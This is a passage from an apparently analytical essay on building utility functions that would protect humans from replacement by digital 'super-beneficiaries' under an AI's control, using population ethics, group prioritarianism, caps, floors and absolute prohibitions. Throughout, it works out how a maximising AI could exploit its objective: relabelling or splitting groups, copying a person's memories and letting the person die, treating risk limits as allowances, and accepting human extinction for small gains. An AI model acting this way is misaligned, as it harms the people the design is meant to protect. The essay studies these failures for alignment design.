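| Critical level of 0.5 | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |
| Prioritarian, square root | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
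| Prioritarian, nothing counts above 1 | 100 | 109 | 1,000 |

Critical-level theories subtract a fixed amount, c, from each person's well-being before adding, so lives barely worth living make the world worse. One replacement changes the score by 10(100 − c) − (1 − c) = 999 − 9c, which is positive when c is below 111. At higher values of c, even the happiest super-beneficiary's life makes the world worse, and the best population is an empty one. Hong draws the same conclusion without the figures.

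Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they apply a concave function to each person's well-being before adding the results. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism*, a paper on setting priorities in health care, mentions the square root as one suggested function and warns that this kind of theory allows unlimited adding-up across people. This adding-up is why prioritarianism fails to protect humans here. A super-beneficiary's 100 units count as only 10, but ten super-beneficiaries replace each human, so each replacement swaps a weighted total of 1 for 100. Even a theory that ignores all well-being above the best human level prefers ten lives to one.

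Total, critical-level and prioritarian theories are all additive, as *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines the term. Each individual contributes an amount that depends only on their own well-being, and the value of the world is the sum. Replacing a human with a super-beneficiary therefore adds the same value whether one human remains or a hundred. Stopping partway through the series can be best only if each extra super-beneficiary adds less value as their number grows.

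Giving extra weight to human well-being does not divide resources between humans and super-beneficiaries. If super-beneficiaries are 1,000 times as efficient at turning resources into well-being, they get everything when each unit of human well-being counts 999 times, and humans get everything when it counts 1,001 times.

*Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) uses a subtler weighting based on connectedness to the agent, measured by how much of the agent's identity, such as its memories and relationships, each being carries. Beings that carry the same information split the weight, so a thousand identical copies count no more than one, which blocks the easiest way to create super-beneficiaries. Hendrycks hopes an AI with a long shared history with particular people would come to treat their flourishing as part of its own good.

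But a capable agent could copy the history. Suppose only one person carries certain memories that make up a fraction c of the agent's identity. If that person has well-being 1, they contribute c to the total. If a super-beneficiary with well-being 100 acquires the same memories, the two split the credit and together contribute 50.5c. If the person then dies, the super-beneficiary gets all the credit and contributes 100c. Under the simplest version of the formula, the agent does best by copying the person's memories and letting the person die. Hendrycks offers the formula only as a starting point, and a better one might avoid this result, but it would have to value the original person for more than the information they hold.

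### What person-affecting views do instead

Person-affecting views, which give us little or no reason to create new people, come in strong and weak versions. On a strong version, one world is better than another only if it is better for someone. Hong is comparing possible future populations, and coming into existence does not make a super-beneficiary better off, so Beneficent Replacement is false on this version. But the worlds with and without humans are then unranked, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

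In weak versions, effects on particular people are one consideration among several. These versions handle ordinary cases better than strong ones do. In an example that Hong adapts from Derek Parfit, using up natural resources raises present people's well-being from 100 to 110 but leaves later generations at 50. If the resources were conserved, different people would be born in later generations, and their well-being would be 100. On a strong view, using up the resources is no worse than conserving them, since nobody who exists is worse off for it. On a weak view, it can be worse because total well-being also counts, but counting total well-being can also make replacing humans acceptable.

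*Repugnance and replacement*, an essay on population ethics, works through a case with three possible futures.

| Future | 8 billion living humans | 1 trillion future humans | Artificial minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | None |
| A+ | 2,000 each | 2,000 each | 10 trillion, at 1 each |
| B | 10 each, killed early | Never born | 11 trillion, at 10,000 each |

Views that count only the people alive now, or only those who will exist whatever we choose, recommend A+, in which humans do very well while ten trillion minds serve them and have lives barely worth living. A version of a view proposed by the economist Partha Dasgupta recommends A. It first rules out any future that is worse than another with the same number of people. This removes A+, because B is better and contains the same 11.008 trillion people. Of the futures left, it recommends whichever is best for the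 people who exist either way. Most of the other views in the essay recommend B.

Dasgupta's view protects humans here, but only because the futures contain the same number of people. According to the essay, adding a single person to one of the futures would stop the first step from discarding anything. The designer would also prefer a future missing from the table, in which humans and artificial minds both do well.

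A long-run optimiser faces a further difficulty because the people who count as existing will change. Shulman and Bostrom note that once super-beneficiaries exist, person-affecting principles no longer protect humans from their claims. Existing digital minds could also benefit from enormous resources by using them to run faster. An agent with this view might see no reason to create the first super-beneficiaries, but if someone else created them, it would have strong reason to give them our resources.

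Copying makes matters worse. In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley (2024) uses cases in which one person splits into two to argue that person-affecting views must either face versions of rival views' problems or turn out not to be very person-affecting. Such cases are fanciful for humans, but software can split whenever someone copies it.

### Group prioritarianism

Hong keeps the prioritarian's concave function and applies it to whole groups. In one of the motivating cases, a nature reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being a year each, while a shopping mall on the same land would eliminate the bears and give 1,000 humans one extra unit each. The mall produces 1,000 units and the reserve 500, yet many people would think it worse to build the mall. Others explain that intuition by the value of biodiversity. Hong suggests that well-being does more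 good in a group that has less of it, and explains reparations for past oppression in the same way.

With two groups, the formula is

total goodness = g(human welfare) + g(super-beneficiary welfare),

where g is increasing and concave, and each group's welfare is the sum of its members' well-being. Let x be the human share. Measure welfare so that humans would have 1 unit if they used everything, and let super-beneficiaries be 1,000 times as efficient. With the square root as g, the agent maximises

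√x + √(1000(1 − x)).

At the best split, moving a little more to either group makes no difference, so the slopes of the two terms must be equal:

1/(2√x) = √1000/(2√(1 − x)).

Squaring both sides gives (1 − x)/x = 1000, so x = 1/1001, or about 0.1%. Beneficent Replacement fails once super-beneficiaries have more than 99.9% of resources, because losing one more human then matters more than gaining ten super-beneficiaries.

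Hong finds it striking that an efficiency ratio of 10,000 would produce a share of 0.01%, the same as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. The match is a coincidence, since the square root was chosen for simplicity and Shulman and Bostrom reached their figure in a different way.

With the natural logarithm as g, the agent maximises ln x + ln(1000(1 − x)), which equals ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln 1000. The last term is constant, so the efficiency of super-beneficiaries doesn't affect the best split, which is exactly half each. Changing from one familiar concave function to another has multiplied the human share by 500.

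### How much curvature a small share needs

Both functions belong to a family that economists use to study inequality. What follows is an illustration built on Hong's formula and goes beyond Hong's own results. Let

g(w) = w^(1−e)/(1 − e),

where e measures curvature. At e = 0 the function is a straight line, at e = 0.5 it is twice the square root, and as e approaches 1 it behaves like the logarithm. Let k be the number of units of welfare that super-beneficiaries get from resources that would give humans one. The slope of g at w is w^(−e), so at the best split

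x^(−e) = k × (k(1 − x))^(−e).

Rearranging gives (1 − x)/x = k^((1−e)/e), and therefore

human share = 1/(1 + k^((1−e)/e)).

The table uses four values of k. The lowest comes from Shulman and Bostrom's illustration of how much less energy a digital mind might need. The highest, a million billion, is the number of simulated minds per biological human that Bostrom's figures for a single star allow.

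| Curvature | k = 120 | k = 1,000 | k = 1 million | k = 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.25 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁵ |
| e = 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| e = 0.75 | 17% | 9% | 1% | 0.001% |
| e approaching 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| e = 2 | 92% | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.99999% |

When e is above 1, the agent cares so much about the worse-off group that it gives humans more resources because we use them inefficiently. As e grows without limit, the agent tries to make the two groups' total welfare equal, which at k = 1,000 requires giving humans 99.9% of all resources.

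Suppose the designer wants humans to have at least one galaxy and at most 1% of resources. At k = 1,000, e must lie between about 0.23 and 0.60. At k = 120 the range is 0.17 to 0.51, and at k = 10¹⁵ it is 0.59 to 0.88. The ranges for k = 120 and k = 10¹⁵ don't overlap, so no single curvature works for every efficiency ratio a reasonable person might have in mind.

Underestimating k does more harm to humans when e is lower. If a designer chose the square root (e = 0.5) expecting k to be 1,000 and it turned out to be 10¹⁵, humans would still get ten million stars. With e = 0.25, the same mistake would leave them only enough energy to feed about forty people. The designer also can't measure k once and build it in, because the agent can keep designing more efficient minds, and every improvement shrinks the human share when e is below 1.

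The logarithm avoids this problem because the human share it produces does not depend on k. It can also produce a small share if the designer multiplies the human term by a small weight. Maximising 0.001 × ln x + 0.999 × ln(k(1 − x)) gives humans exactly 0.1%. The narrow range of e therefore comes from treating the two groups equally. A weight removes that restriction, but the designer then has to justify the weight, for example as the outcome of a bargain.

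### A small share comes with weak protection

Hong sets uncertainty aside, but an agent in the real world chooses between gambles. If it uses total goodness as its utility function, we can infer little about the risks it will take with humans from the share it gives them under ideal conditions.

With the square root and k = 1,000 again, total goodness at the best split is √1001, about 31.64. If humans die out and super-beneficiaries get everything, it is √1000, about 31.62. Extinction therefore reduces total goodness by 0.05%. If the agent must choose between a 90% chance of the best split and a 90.1% chance of the future without humans, with nothing of value otherwise, the expected values are 28.47 and 28.49. It lets humans die out, as the simple utilitarian did in the earlier version of this choice.

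This weakness exists for any e below 1. The fraction of total goodness lost when humans die out is 1 − (1 − x)^e, where x is the best human share, and for small shares this is close to e times x. If the best human share is a billionth of resources, an AI maximizing such a function will accept human extinction in exchange for an improvement of less than a billionth in its chances elsewhere.

When e is 1 or more, the problem reverses. As human welfare approaches zero, g falls without limit, so nothing could make up for extinction. But no real plan reduces the probability of extinction to exactly zero, so every plan has an expected utility of minus infinity and the agent has no basis for choosing between them. The weighted logarithm has the same defect. Curvature can set the human share, but securing it also requires something like a floor under human welfare.

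### Who belongs to which group

Group prioritarianism becomes ordinary prioritarianism if everyone is a group of one, and total welfare maximisation if everyone belongs to a single group. Both of those views allow replacement, so group prioritarianism can rule it out only if the group boundaries are drawn somewhere between these extremes.

Hong suggests that a distinction matters when it helps to explain vast differences in well-being. The distinction between humans and super-beneficiaries clearly does, while the number of hairs on someone's head does not. A critic could propose the group of people with exactly Bob's level of well-being. Hong answers that this group isn't relevant, since nobody thinks that belonging to it is what makes a transfer to those people improve the world. On this account, our judgments about distribution help to decide what the groups are, so we cannot define the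 groups first and then use them to work out the right distribution. Hong compares this to David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened. In that theory, the truth of counterfactuals depends on how similar possible worlds are, but we judge similarity partly by which counterfactuals seem true.

This is a respectable way to do philosophy, but an agent that maximises a function will look for whichever boundaries raise its score. It can exploit the choice of boundaries in at least three ways.

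It could split super-beneficiaries into many groups. With n equal groups of them, the formula becomes

human share = 1/(1 + n × k^((1−e)/e)).

The number of groups acts as an implicit weight. With a thousand groups, the human share under the square root would fall from 0.1% to one part in a million. Even under the logarithm, where changing k had no effect on the share, humans would get only 0.1% if there were 999 other groups.

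The agent could also relabel super-beneficiaries as humans. Suppose humans have 1 unit of welfare, super-beneficiaries have a million, and total goodness is the sum of the square roots of the two groups' welfare, which is 1 + 1,000 = 1,001. If half the super-beneficiaries now count as human, the total rises to about 1,414, although nobody's life has changed. The agent could then take away 40% of everyone's well-being and still score about 1,095, which is more than the original 1,001. Actual humans would also lose their protection, because they would be a negligible part of a group that was already doing well.

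*Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) describes the same flaw in another theory, which adds up the average welfare of each generation. Moving one person's birth to a later generation can raise both generations' averages even if it makes everyone worse off. "Okies" in the title refers to Will Rogers's joke that when the Okies left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence in both states. Tarsney and colleagues conclude that individuals, not birth cohorts, are the basic objects of moral concern. Their argument applies to Hong's theory wherever an individual can belong to different groups in different outcomes.

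The remaining way for the agent to increase total goodness is to turn humans into super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom mention that enhanced or uploaded people might share some of the advantages of digital minds. If people became as efficient as digital minds, total goodness under the square root would rise from 31.6 to 44.7, and the best human share would rise from 0.1% to half. Group prioritarianism therefore keeps the human share small only while humans stay inefficient, and it gives the agent a strong motive to make them more efficient. The requirement of informed consent would have to stop the agent from acting on that motive without people's agreement.

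Hong answers the splitting problem by arguing that we can't really put each new super-beneficiary in a new group, because we would have to treat every group in a completely different way socially. That seems right for human societies, but a superintelligence that designs minds could give each kind a different nature and a very different level of well-being, which are the differences Hong uses to identify a relevant group.

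It is no safer to teach the agent that humans are special and leave it to work out why. *Absolutist AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical system trained to value some collection of humans above any collection of super-beneficiaries. Since other beings can have identical experiences, the system might reasonably infer that humans are valuable because of their DNA. It might then replace us with non-sentient creatures that have human DNA.

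The designer can block most of this by fixing two groups in advance, one for humans under the previous section's historical definition and one for everyone else. This gives up Hong's hope of finding the groups that really matter, but robust boundaries are more important in a utility function than the correct theory of groups.

Even then, the function protects humanity as a group, not the individuals in it. Hong adds up well-being within the human group, so the agent would replace today's people with a larger or happier set of descendants who used the same resources. The previous section's limit on each person's risk has to protect individuals separately.

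### Ancient Egyptians and distant aliens

Parfit objected to maximising average welfare because it makes the value of having a child depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived. If they were happy enough, any child born today would lower the average of all lives ever lived, and so make the world worse. Hong admits that group prioritarianism has a similar feature. Suppose the only groups are Egyptians and non-Egyptians, and that Asim, an Egyptian, is exactly as well off as Brandon, a non-Egyptian. Whether a chocolate bar does more good if given to Asim or to Brandon then depends on how well the two groups have done throughout history.

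Hong replies that group prioritarianism, unlike the average view, never implies that benefiting someone or continuing a group's existence makes the world worse. Hong adds that sensitivity to history may be an advantage, since reparations compensate people for past injustice even after the two groups have become equally well off.

Past human welfare would hardly affect the choices of an agent with millions of galaxies to distribute, because it is tiny by comparison. Welfare elsewhere in the universe could matter enormously. Tarsney and colleagues point out that theories of this kind may make our choices depend on aliens too far away for us ever to contact. Suppose such aliens have already created super-beneficiaries with b times as much welfare as all our reachable resources could produce. Under the square root with k = 1,000, the best human share becomes (1 + b)/1001. If b is 9, humans get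 1%. If b is 1,000, they get everything, because the universe already has so many super-beneficiaries that adding more does almost no good.

This happens because anything the agent can add covers only a short stretch of the curve, which is also why a bounded function is nearly linear in a vast universe. Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for several other non-additive theories. When the background population, meaning everyone our choices don't affect, is large enough, these theories start to recommend the same choices as an additive theory. They also argue that the actual background population may well be large enough for this to matter in practice.

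A designer can avoid the problem by counting only welfare that comes from resources under the agent's control. This looks arbitrary as a claim about what is good, since an alien's happiness is as real as anyone's, but it is a sensible enough rule for dividing resources. It also prevents a discovery in astronomy from changing what humans get.

### Neglecting the masses

Hong regards another case as much more worrying. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals. The Masses are people whose lives are barely worth living, but who are so numerous that their total welfare is greater. A rare resource could either double the well-being of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal, with a life that is merely okay. If g is concave enough and the Masses are numerous enough, group prioritarianism implies that the resource should go to creating the royal rather than helping an enormous number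 of poor people, even though the theory is meant to help disadvantaged groups.

In one reply, Hong suggests measuring a group's welfare differently. Under the philosopher Thomas Hurka's "variable value" view, extra people add a lot to a small population but very little to a large one, where raising the average matters more. The Masses would then count as the worse-off group. Hong's other reply is to accept the result. From an insect's point of view, humans are the Few. A theory that always favoured the Masses might give all our resources to insects, and one that always favoured the Few might give them all to super-beneficiaries. Hong considers group prioritarianism a reasonable middle ground and says that "sacrifices must be made for the sake of human survival".

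The objection matters less for a small human share than one might expect. In the family of functions used above, when e is below 1, doubling a group's welfare adds more to total goodness the larger that welfare already is. At e = 1, doubling always adds the same amount, about 0.69. One more okay life among the royals less than doubles their total, so the agent helps the Masses. Hong's bad result occurs only when e is above 1, and a designer has already ruled out those values because they would give humans most of the universe.

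### Worlds that no single number can rank

Creating new groups can raise total goodness even when it involves an injustice. Hong imagines a society with 1,000 units of welfare that begins to oppress its bald members slightly and so divides into two groups with nearly 500 units each. If each group's goodness is the square root of its welfare, total goodness rises from about 31.6 to nearly 44.7.

To avoid this absurdity, Hong adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations that contain different groups are incomparable. Under this principle, oppressing bald people does not make the world better, though Hong concedes that it does not make the world worse either. A weaker principle would count effects on groups as one consideration among several. Hong rejects it because the gain in total welfare might then outweigh the loss of humanity.

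Hong applies the strong principle to three futures: one with only humans, one with both humans and super-beneficiaries, and one where super-beneficiaries have replaced humans. Humanity already exists, so it counts as a group in all three, even where it has died out. The future with only humans is incomparable with the other two because it lacks the group of super-beneficiaries. The other two contain the same groups, so Hong can still say that keeping humans is better than replacing them.

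No utility function can represent this ranking. A utility function assigns each future a number, so it has to rank the humans-only future above the shared one, below it, or level with it. The first two contradict the principle directly. If the function ranks them level, then a slightly improved shared future, in which one super-beneficiary is happier, must score higher than the original shared future and therefore higher than the humans-only future, which the principle also forbids.

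Tarsney and Thomas note that a set of functions can often represent such gaps, if one outcome counts as better only when every function in the set ranks it higher. For Hong's view, each function could be total goodness plus a constant, c, that is added if super-beneficiaries have ever existed, with one function for every positive or negative value of c. The functions differ on whether creating super-beneficiaries is better, but once super-beneficiaries exist, they all rank futures with and without humans the same way, because each function adds the same c to both.

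An agent with a set of functions needs another rule for when they disagree, such as a rule to leave things as they are or to ask humans to decide. Otherwise the designer has to choose a single value of c, which means deciding how good it is for digital minds to exist at all. Someone who wants most resources to serve other ends has largely made that decision already. But a single c lets the function compare worlds with different groups again, so the agent regains its incentive to create new groups unless the designer has fixed the list.

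## Caps, floors and absolute rules

Under most of the functions in the previous section, humans get less as digital minds become more efficient. A designer can weaken this link by putting a ceiling on the value of human welfare and leaving all other value linear. Let h be the resources that humans get, and let R be all the resources under the agent's control. The agent maximises

U = A(1 − e^(−h/s)) + b(R − h).

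A is the most that human welfare can add to the total, and s sets how quickly its contribution approaches that maximum. The contribution is 63% of A when h equals s, and 95% when h is three times s. Each unit of resources that goes to other ends adds b to the total.

### What a ceiling gives humans

Giving humans one more unit of resources raises the human term by (A/s)e^(−h/s) and lowers the other term by b. At the best split the gain equals the loss:

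(A/s)e^(−h/s) = b.

Dividing both sides by A/s and taking logarithms gives

h = s ln(A/(bs)).

The amount humans get, h, does not depend on the agent's total resources, R. It is the same whether the agent controls a hundred galaxies or 20 billion, although an agent with less than h would give humans everything it has. Humans fall short of the ceiling by a fraction bs/A.

| A/(bs) | Resources for humans | Fraction of attainable human value |
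|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | None | 0% |
| 10 | 2.3s | 90% |
| 1,000 | 6.9s | 99.9% |
| 1 million | 13.8s | 99.9999% |

Humans get nothing when A is at most bs, because even their first unit of resources then adds no more value (A/s) than it would elsewhere (b). If the designer sets the ratio A/(bs) to a million and wants humans to have one galaxy, s must be about 0.072 galaxies, and A must equal the value of about 72,000 galaxies devoted to other ends.

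The logarithm makes this design less sensitive to errors in the designer's estimates. If digital minds turn out to be a thousand times as efficient as the designer expected, b rises a thousandfold and humans get half as much. Under group prioritarianism with the square root, they would get about a thousandth as much. Even with the logarithm, though, another thousandfold improvement would leave humans with nothing. The previous section's efficiency ratios ran from 120 to a million billion, so a cautious designer who expects the lowest might set A/(bs) at 10²⁰. Humans would then get 46s if the lowest ratio is right and 16s if the highest is.

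The ceiling has to apply to a fixed number of claims. If each new person came with a new ceiling, then at a ratio of a million, each would take 13.8bs of value from other ends and add almost 1,000,000bs, so the agent would do best by filling the universe with people. The historical definition of humanity avoids this as long as the number of claims stays fixed.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AIs to value money and computing power on the same curve, so that a modest payment could keep a misaligned AI from rebelling. In its main example, the AI prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the whole universe. The human term in U likewise ranks a 51% chance of 3.94s for humans above a 50% chance of everything. On this curve, choices between gambles do not depend on how much humans already have. The curve also satisfies the usual axioms of expected utility, so the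 standard arguments against incoherent preferences give a reflective agent no reason to abandon it.

The curve falls steeply below zero, and in the same essay Forethought warns of a hypothetical AI that values only human welfare and drives humanity extinct to remove a tiny risk of something worse. At h = −13.8s the human term is about −1,000,000A, so a chance of slightly more than one in a million of that outcome would outweigh an almost perfect future. The designer should therefore use h to measure resources, which cannot fall below zero, and deal with suffering separately.

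### Where the ceiling goes

Putting one ceiling on all value usually fails to make an agent satisfied with a modest success, as Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* explains. It gives extinction a value of 0 and the best future we could realistically achieve a value of 1, and calls a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. On an easygoing moral view, a wide range of futures are mostly great, but on a fussy view hardly any are (less than 1%, say) unless people deliberately aim for the best.

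Linear views are fussy for two reasons. A civilisation that filled the Milky Way and stopped there would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Forethought also expects the best uses of resources to produce far more value per unit than nearly all others, so a civilisation would have to put its resources to almost exactly the right use to achieve most of what was possible. Linear views also favour extreme gambles. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed common-sense utopia in our solar system and a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise. Since the solar system has one star out of 10²², the gamble is worth about 10¹⁷ times as much on a linear view.

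That result makes a ceiling attractive, but a ceiling on the value of the whole universe helps little if, as the first section noted, alien civilisations have created so much that the function is nearly linear over the range we can affect. Suppose that our civilisation could add at most 1 unit, that aliens have created a million, and that a universe containing W units has a value of W/(W + 1,000,000). Using half of our resources well would then add 50.00001% as much value as using all of them well. An agent with this function would have hardly any more reason than a linear maximiser to leave a galaxy for humans.

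The alternative is a ceiling on the difference that humanity makes, which counts only what happens in our part of the universe. Let D be the value we add, and let its worth be D/(D + 1), where 1 unit is a common-sense utopia around one star. That utopia scores 0.5 however many aliens exist, and the other 10²² stars can at most double the score. This works only if the ceiling is low. A higher one makes the curve nearly straight over the range we can reach (MacAskill 2025, *Better Futures*). Even with a low ceiling, tiny amounts of suffering can greatly lower the score if the view counts goods and bads separately.

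Views like this have a serious theoretical defect. According to MacAskill, they violate stochastic dominance. One plan stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach at least one level. Suppose aliens have created either nothing or 100 units of value, with equal probability, and we must choose between two plans.

| | We add, if aliens created nothing | We add, if aliens created 100 | Possible totals for the universe |
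|---|---|---|---|
| Steady plan | 100 | 100 | 100 or 200 |
| Lopsided plan | 201 | 0 | 100 or 201 |

An agent that looks only at the difference it makes, and values adding D units at D/(D + 100), scores the steady plan 0.50 and the lopsided plan 0.33. It therefore chooses the steady plan, even though the lopsided plan gives the universe better prospects.

*Better difference-making views* proposes several repairs. One is to sort each plan's outcomes from worst to best before comparing them with the outcomes of doing nothing. Doing nothing gives totals of 0 and 100. Compared with these, the steady plan adds 100 and 100 while the lopsided plan adds 100 and 101, so the agent now picks the lopsided plan. But this repair makes the agent's choices depend on aliens again. If the agent is very unsure how much value they have created, a gamble with our own future shifts every point in the sorted list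 by roughly the gamble's average gain, so the agent becomes almost risk-neutral, like a linear maximiser.

The defect matters most to someone who wants to do as much good as possible, wherever it occurs, and is a much weaker objection to a ceiling on the human term alone. The lopsided plan is better only if alien welfare can make up for ours, and a designer who promises people secure lives has already decided that it cannot. So it makes sense for U to combine an easygoing human term, which a few multiples of s nearly satisfy, with a fussy term for everything else.

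### A floor with strict priority

The ceiling A affects both how much humans get and how much risk the agent will take with their survival. In the one-galaxy example, human extinction loses as much value as losing 72,000 galaxies, or 0.0004% of the 20 billion within reach. The agent would accept extinction to gain slightly more than that elsewhere, and a fixed A counts for even less if R turns out to be larger. But with A/(bs) at 10²⁰, the agent would sacrifice nearly everything to make extinction a little less likely.

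A floor appears to separate protecting humans from pursuing other ends, since the agent must secure a minimum for humans before it may pursue anything else. Philosophers call this lexical priority because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letters of two words matter only if the first letters match.

Making a breach of the floor infinitely bad would have the same flaw as the logarithm in the previous section. Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates it with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. All three cure it, but their chances of causing a fatal reaction are 20%, 1% and one in a hundred million. If death is infinitely bad, all three drugs score the same, and the doctor has no reason to avoid the first.

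The agent can avoid this by keeping two separate scores. It compares plans by the probability that the floor holds, and uses the value of other ends only to break ties. The doctor now picks the safest drug. But two plans almost never tie exactly, so other ends hardly ever affect the agent's choice.

Capping an AI's utility does not necessarily limit the resources it uses. LessWrong's *Mild optimization* gives the example of an AI whose utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. A second pink car adds no utility, but the AI still prefers a 0.9999 chance of success to a 0.999 chance. If each extra bit of energy makes success slightly more likely, the AI will use all the energy in the universe. Huemer's *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010) gives a similar example about charity. If one artistic masterpiece outweighs any amount of poverty relief, and almost anyone might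 produce a masterpiece with enough training, then art schools should get every donation.

To estimate how much protection might take, suppose the agent uses a fraction G of all resources to guard humans, and the chance that the floor fails is c/G, where c is one in a million. Doubling G halves the risk, but no value of G eliminates it.

| Rule | Resources spent on guarding | Chance that the floor fails |
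|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 100% | 0.0001% |
| Accept a chance of 10⁻⁵ | 10% | 0.001% |
| Accept a chance of 10⁻³ | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Strict priority leaves nothing for digital minds. The other two rules leave them far more, but even the more relaxed one uses 20 million galaxies to guard people who might have only one galaxy themselves. Limiting the human share to a tiny fraction therefore leaves largely open how much protecting humans will take from other ends.

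The figures depend on the assumed curve, and nobody knows the real one. Suppose each additional millionth of all resources cut the risk by 63%, so that the chance of failure was e^(−G/0.000001). Limiting that chance to 10⁻³ would then take 0.0007% of resources, and limiting it to 10⁻⁵ would take 0.0012%. Strict priority would still take everything, because using more resources would always reduce the risk further.

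### Accepting a small chance of failure

Rules that accept a stated risk are called chance constraints. The agent maximises the value of other ends while keeping the probability that the floor fails at or below ε. On the c/G curve, this means spending G = c/ε on guarding.

According to LessWrong, an agent that accepts a threshold won't necessarily stop there. An AI that needs only a 95% chance of painting a car pink can still choose a plan with a 99.999999% chance, or build a more aggressive AI to do the job. A chance constraint is safer in this respect as long as the agent has something else to maximise, since any galaxy it uses for unnecessary guarding is unavailable for digital minds.

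Researchers already train small systems in similar ways. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) surveys reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, and describes methods that put one objective first but tolerate a specified loss in it. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) gives an example with three actions. One breaks no rules and earns 10 points, another has an expected violation of 0.2 and earns 15, and the last has an expected violation of 1 and earns 20. A system that gives strict priority to avoiding violations chooses the 10-point action, while one with a tolerance of 0.2 can choose the 15-point action.

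In experiments with simulated tasks, *LexiSafe* (2026) prioritized safety, such as not crashing or speeding, over reward. The trained system reliably kept to the limits, while one that gave crashes only a small weight often broke them to earn more reward. *LexiSafe* counted a system as safe once its score for safety violations fell below 1, so the standard still allowed some violations. These results show that engineers can train a priority into a small system, but they provide little evidence about how an agent controlling galaxies would behave.

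Chance constraints raise three difficulties for such an agent. The first is that there may be no plan that satisfies the limit. If c were one in ten thousand, keeping the risk to 10⁻⁵ would take ten times all existing resources. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026), which recommends filtering actions through constraints before optimising, also raises the possibility that no action passes. The obvious fallback is to minimise the risk, but that would bring back strict priority.

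Huemer's second objection is that a risk threshold can permit each of two acts but forbid the pair. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the agent is considering two projects, each with an independent 0.06% chance of breaching the floor. Each is acceptable on its own, but together they carry a risk of about 0.12%. This objection is strong against a limit on single acts but much weaker against a limit on the agent's whole plan for the future, which would allow either project but not both.

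The remaining problem is that the agent can treat a limit on the whole plan's risk as an allowance. Suppose there is a 0.05% chance of a war in which defending humans would take vast resources. With a limit of 0.1%, the agent could decide in advance to abandon humans if that war came. The overall risk would stay within the limit, but the people living through the war would have no protection.

A large finite bonus handles these cases better. Let v be the fraction of all resources that serve other ends, and let the agent maximise

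M × (1 if the floor holds, 0 if it fails) + v.

If we ignore the tiny human share, v is 1 − G, so expected utility is M(1 − c/G) + 1 − G. This is highest at G = √(Mc), or at G = 1 if √(Mc) exceeds 1. If c is one in a million, the agent spends 0.1% of resources on guarding when M = 1 and 1% when M = 100. It spends everything on guarding only when M reaches a million.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, argues that finite penalties cannot in general replace hard constraints. Its example is an act that usually brings a large reward but occasionally breaks a rule. If the chance of a breach is one in a million, the penalty must be about a million times the reward to prevent the act. But v never exceeds 1, so the agent would never add more than 1/M to the chance of failure to benefit other ends.

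The bonus also gives the agent a reason to defend humans during the war, and it still works when no plan meets a fixed limit. But it doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If c were one in ten thousand, an agent with M = 1 would spend 1% of resources and leave a 1% chance of failure, a hundred times the requirement's limit for humanity as a whole. So the designer would have to know roughly how hard protection is before choosing M.

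### Absolute prohibitions

Unlike a floor, which concerns what happens to humans no matter who causes it, an absolute prohibition concerns only what the agent does. In *Absolutist AI*, the philosopher Mitchell Barrington proposes training AI systems to refuse certain acts no matter how much value those acts would produce.

One of his cases is replacing humans with super-beneficiaries. An absolutist AI could agree that this would produce far more happiness and still refuse, because it has a duty not to kill. The refusal does not depend on a false belief about how much humans matter, so the AI would still refuse after learning more about super-beneficiaries.

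Barrington also gives a reason to want such rules even if absolutism is false. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that killing millions of people would be right, and a one in a thousand chance that we have built an AI with a faulty goal that would lead it to do so. If the AI then tries to kill millions of people, a faulty goal is a million times more likely to be the cause than a correct moral insight. The argument assumes only that engineers are more likely to give an AI such a goal than mass killing is to be right.

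Absolute rules are harder to apply to risky actions. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that a literal rule against killing might forbid an AI to drive, since any journey could end in a fatal accident. Yet a rule that applied only to certain death would forbid almost nothing. Barrington proposes calculating the expected number of duty violations and rounding it to the nearest multiple of some number n. If n is 0.1, a 1% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may take that risk if it has a good enough reason. A 20% risk stays at 0.2, so no benefit could justify choosing it over a safe alternative.

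Other philosophers would round small probabilities to zero instead. Barrington objects that a one-in-a-billion risk of killing one person would then count the same as a one-in-a-billion risk of killing everyone. Under his rule, the second risk amounts to eight expected deaths, so the AI must avoid it.

But no single value of n suits both individuals and humanity. With n at 0.1, the AI could not accept even a one-in-a-hundred-billion chance of killing eight billion people, and almost any large project in space might carry that much risk. To allow a 0.01% chance, which is 800,000 expected deaths, n would have to be about 1.6 million. The AI could then deliberately kill several hundred thousand people for something more valuable. Barrington says that n should depend on the context, and treats killings as adding up evenly only for simplicity. A designer could therefore set separate duties, one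 limiting the risk to each person and another limiting the risk to humanity.

Here too, an AI could evade the rule by splitting a forbidden act into many steps, each with a risk small enough to round to zero. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI's past risks accumulate, which has much the same effect as limiting the whole plan's risk.

### Why no utility function can express the rule

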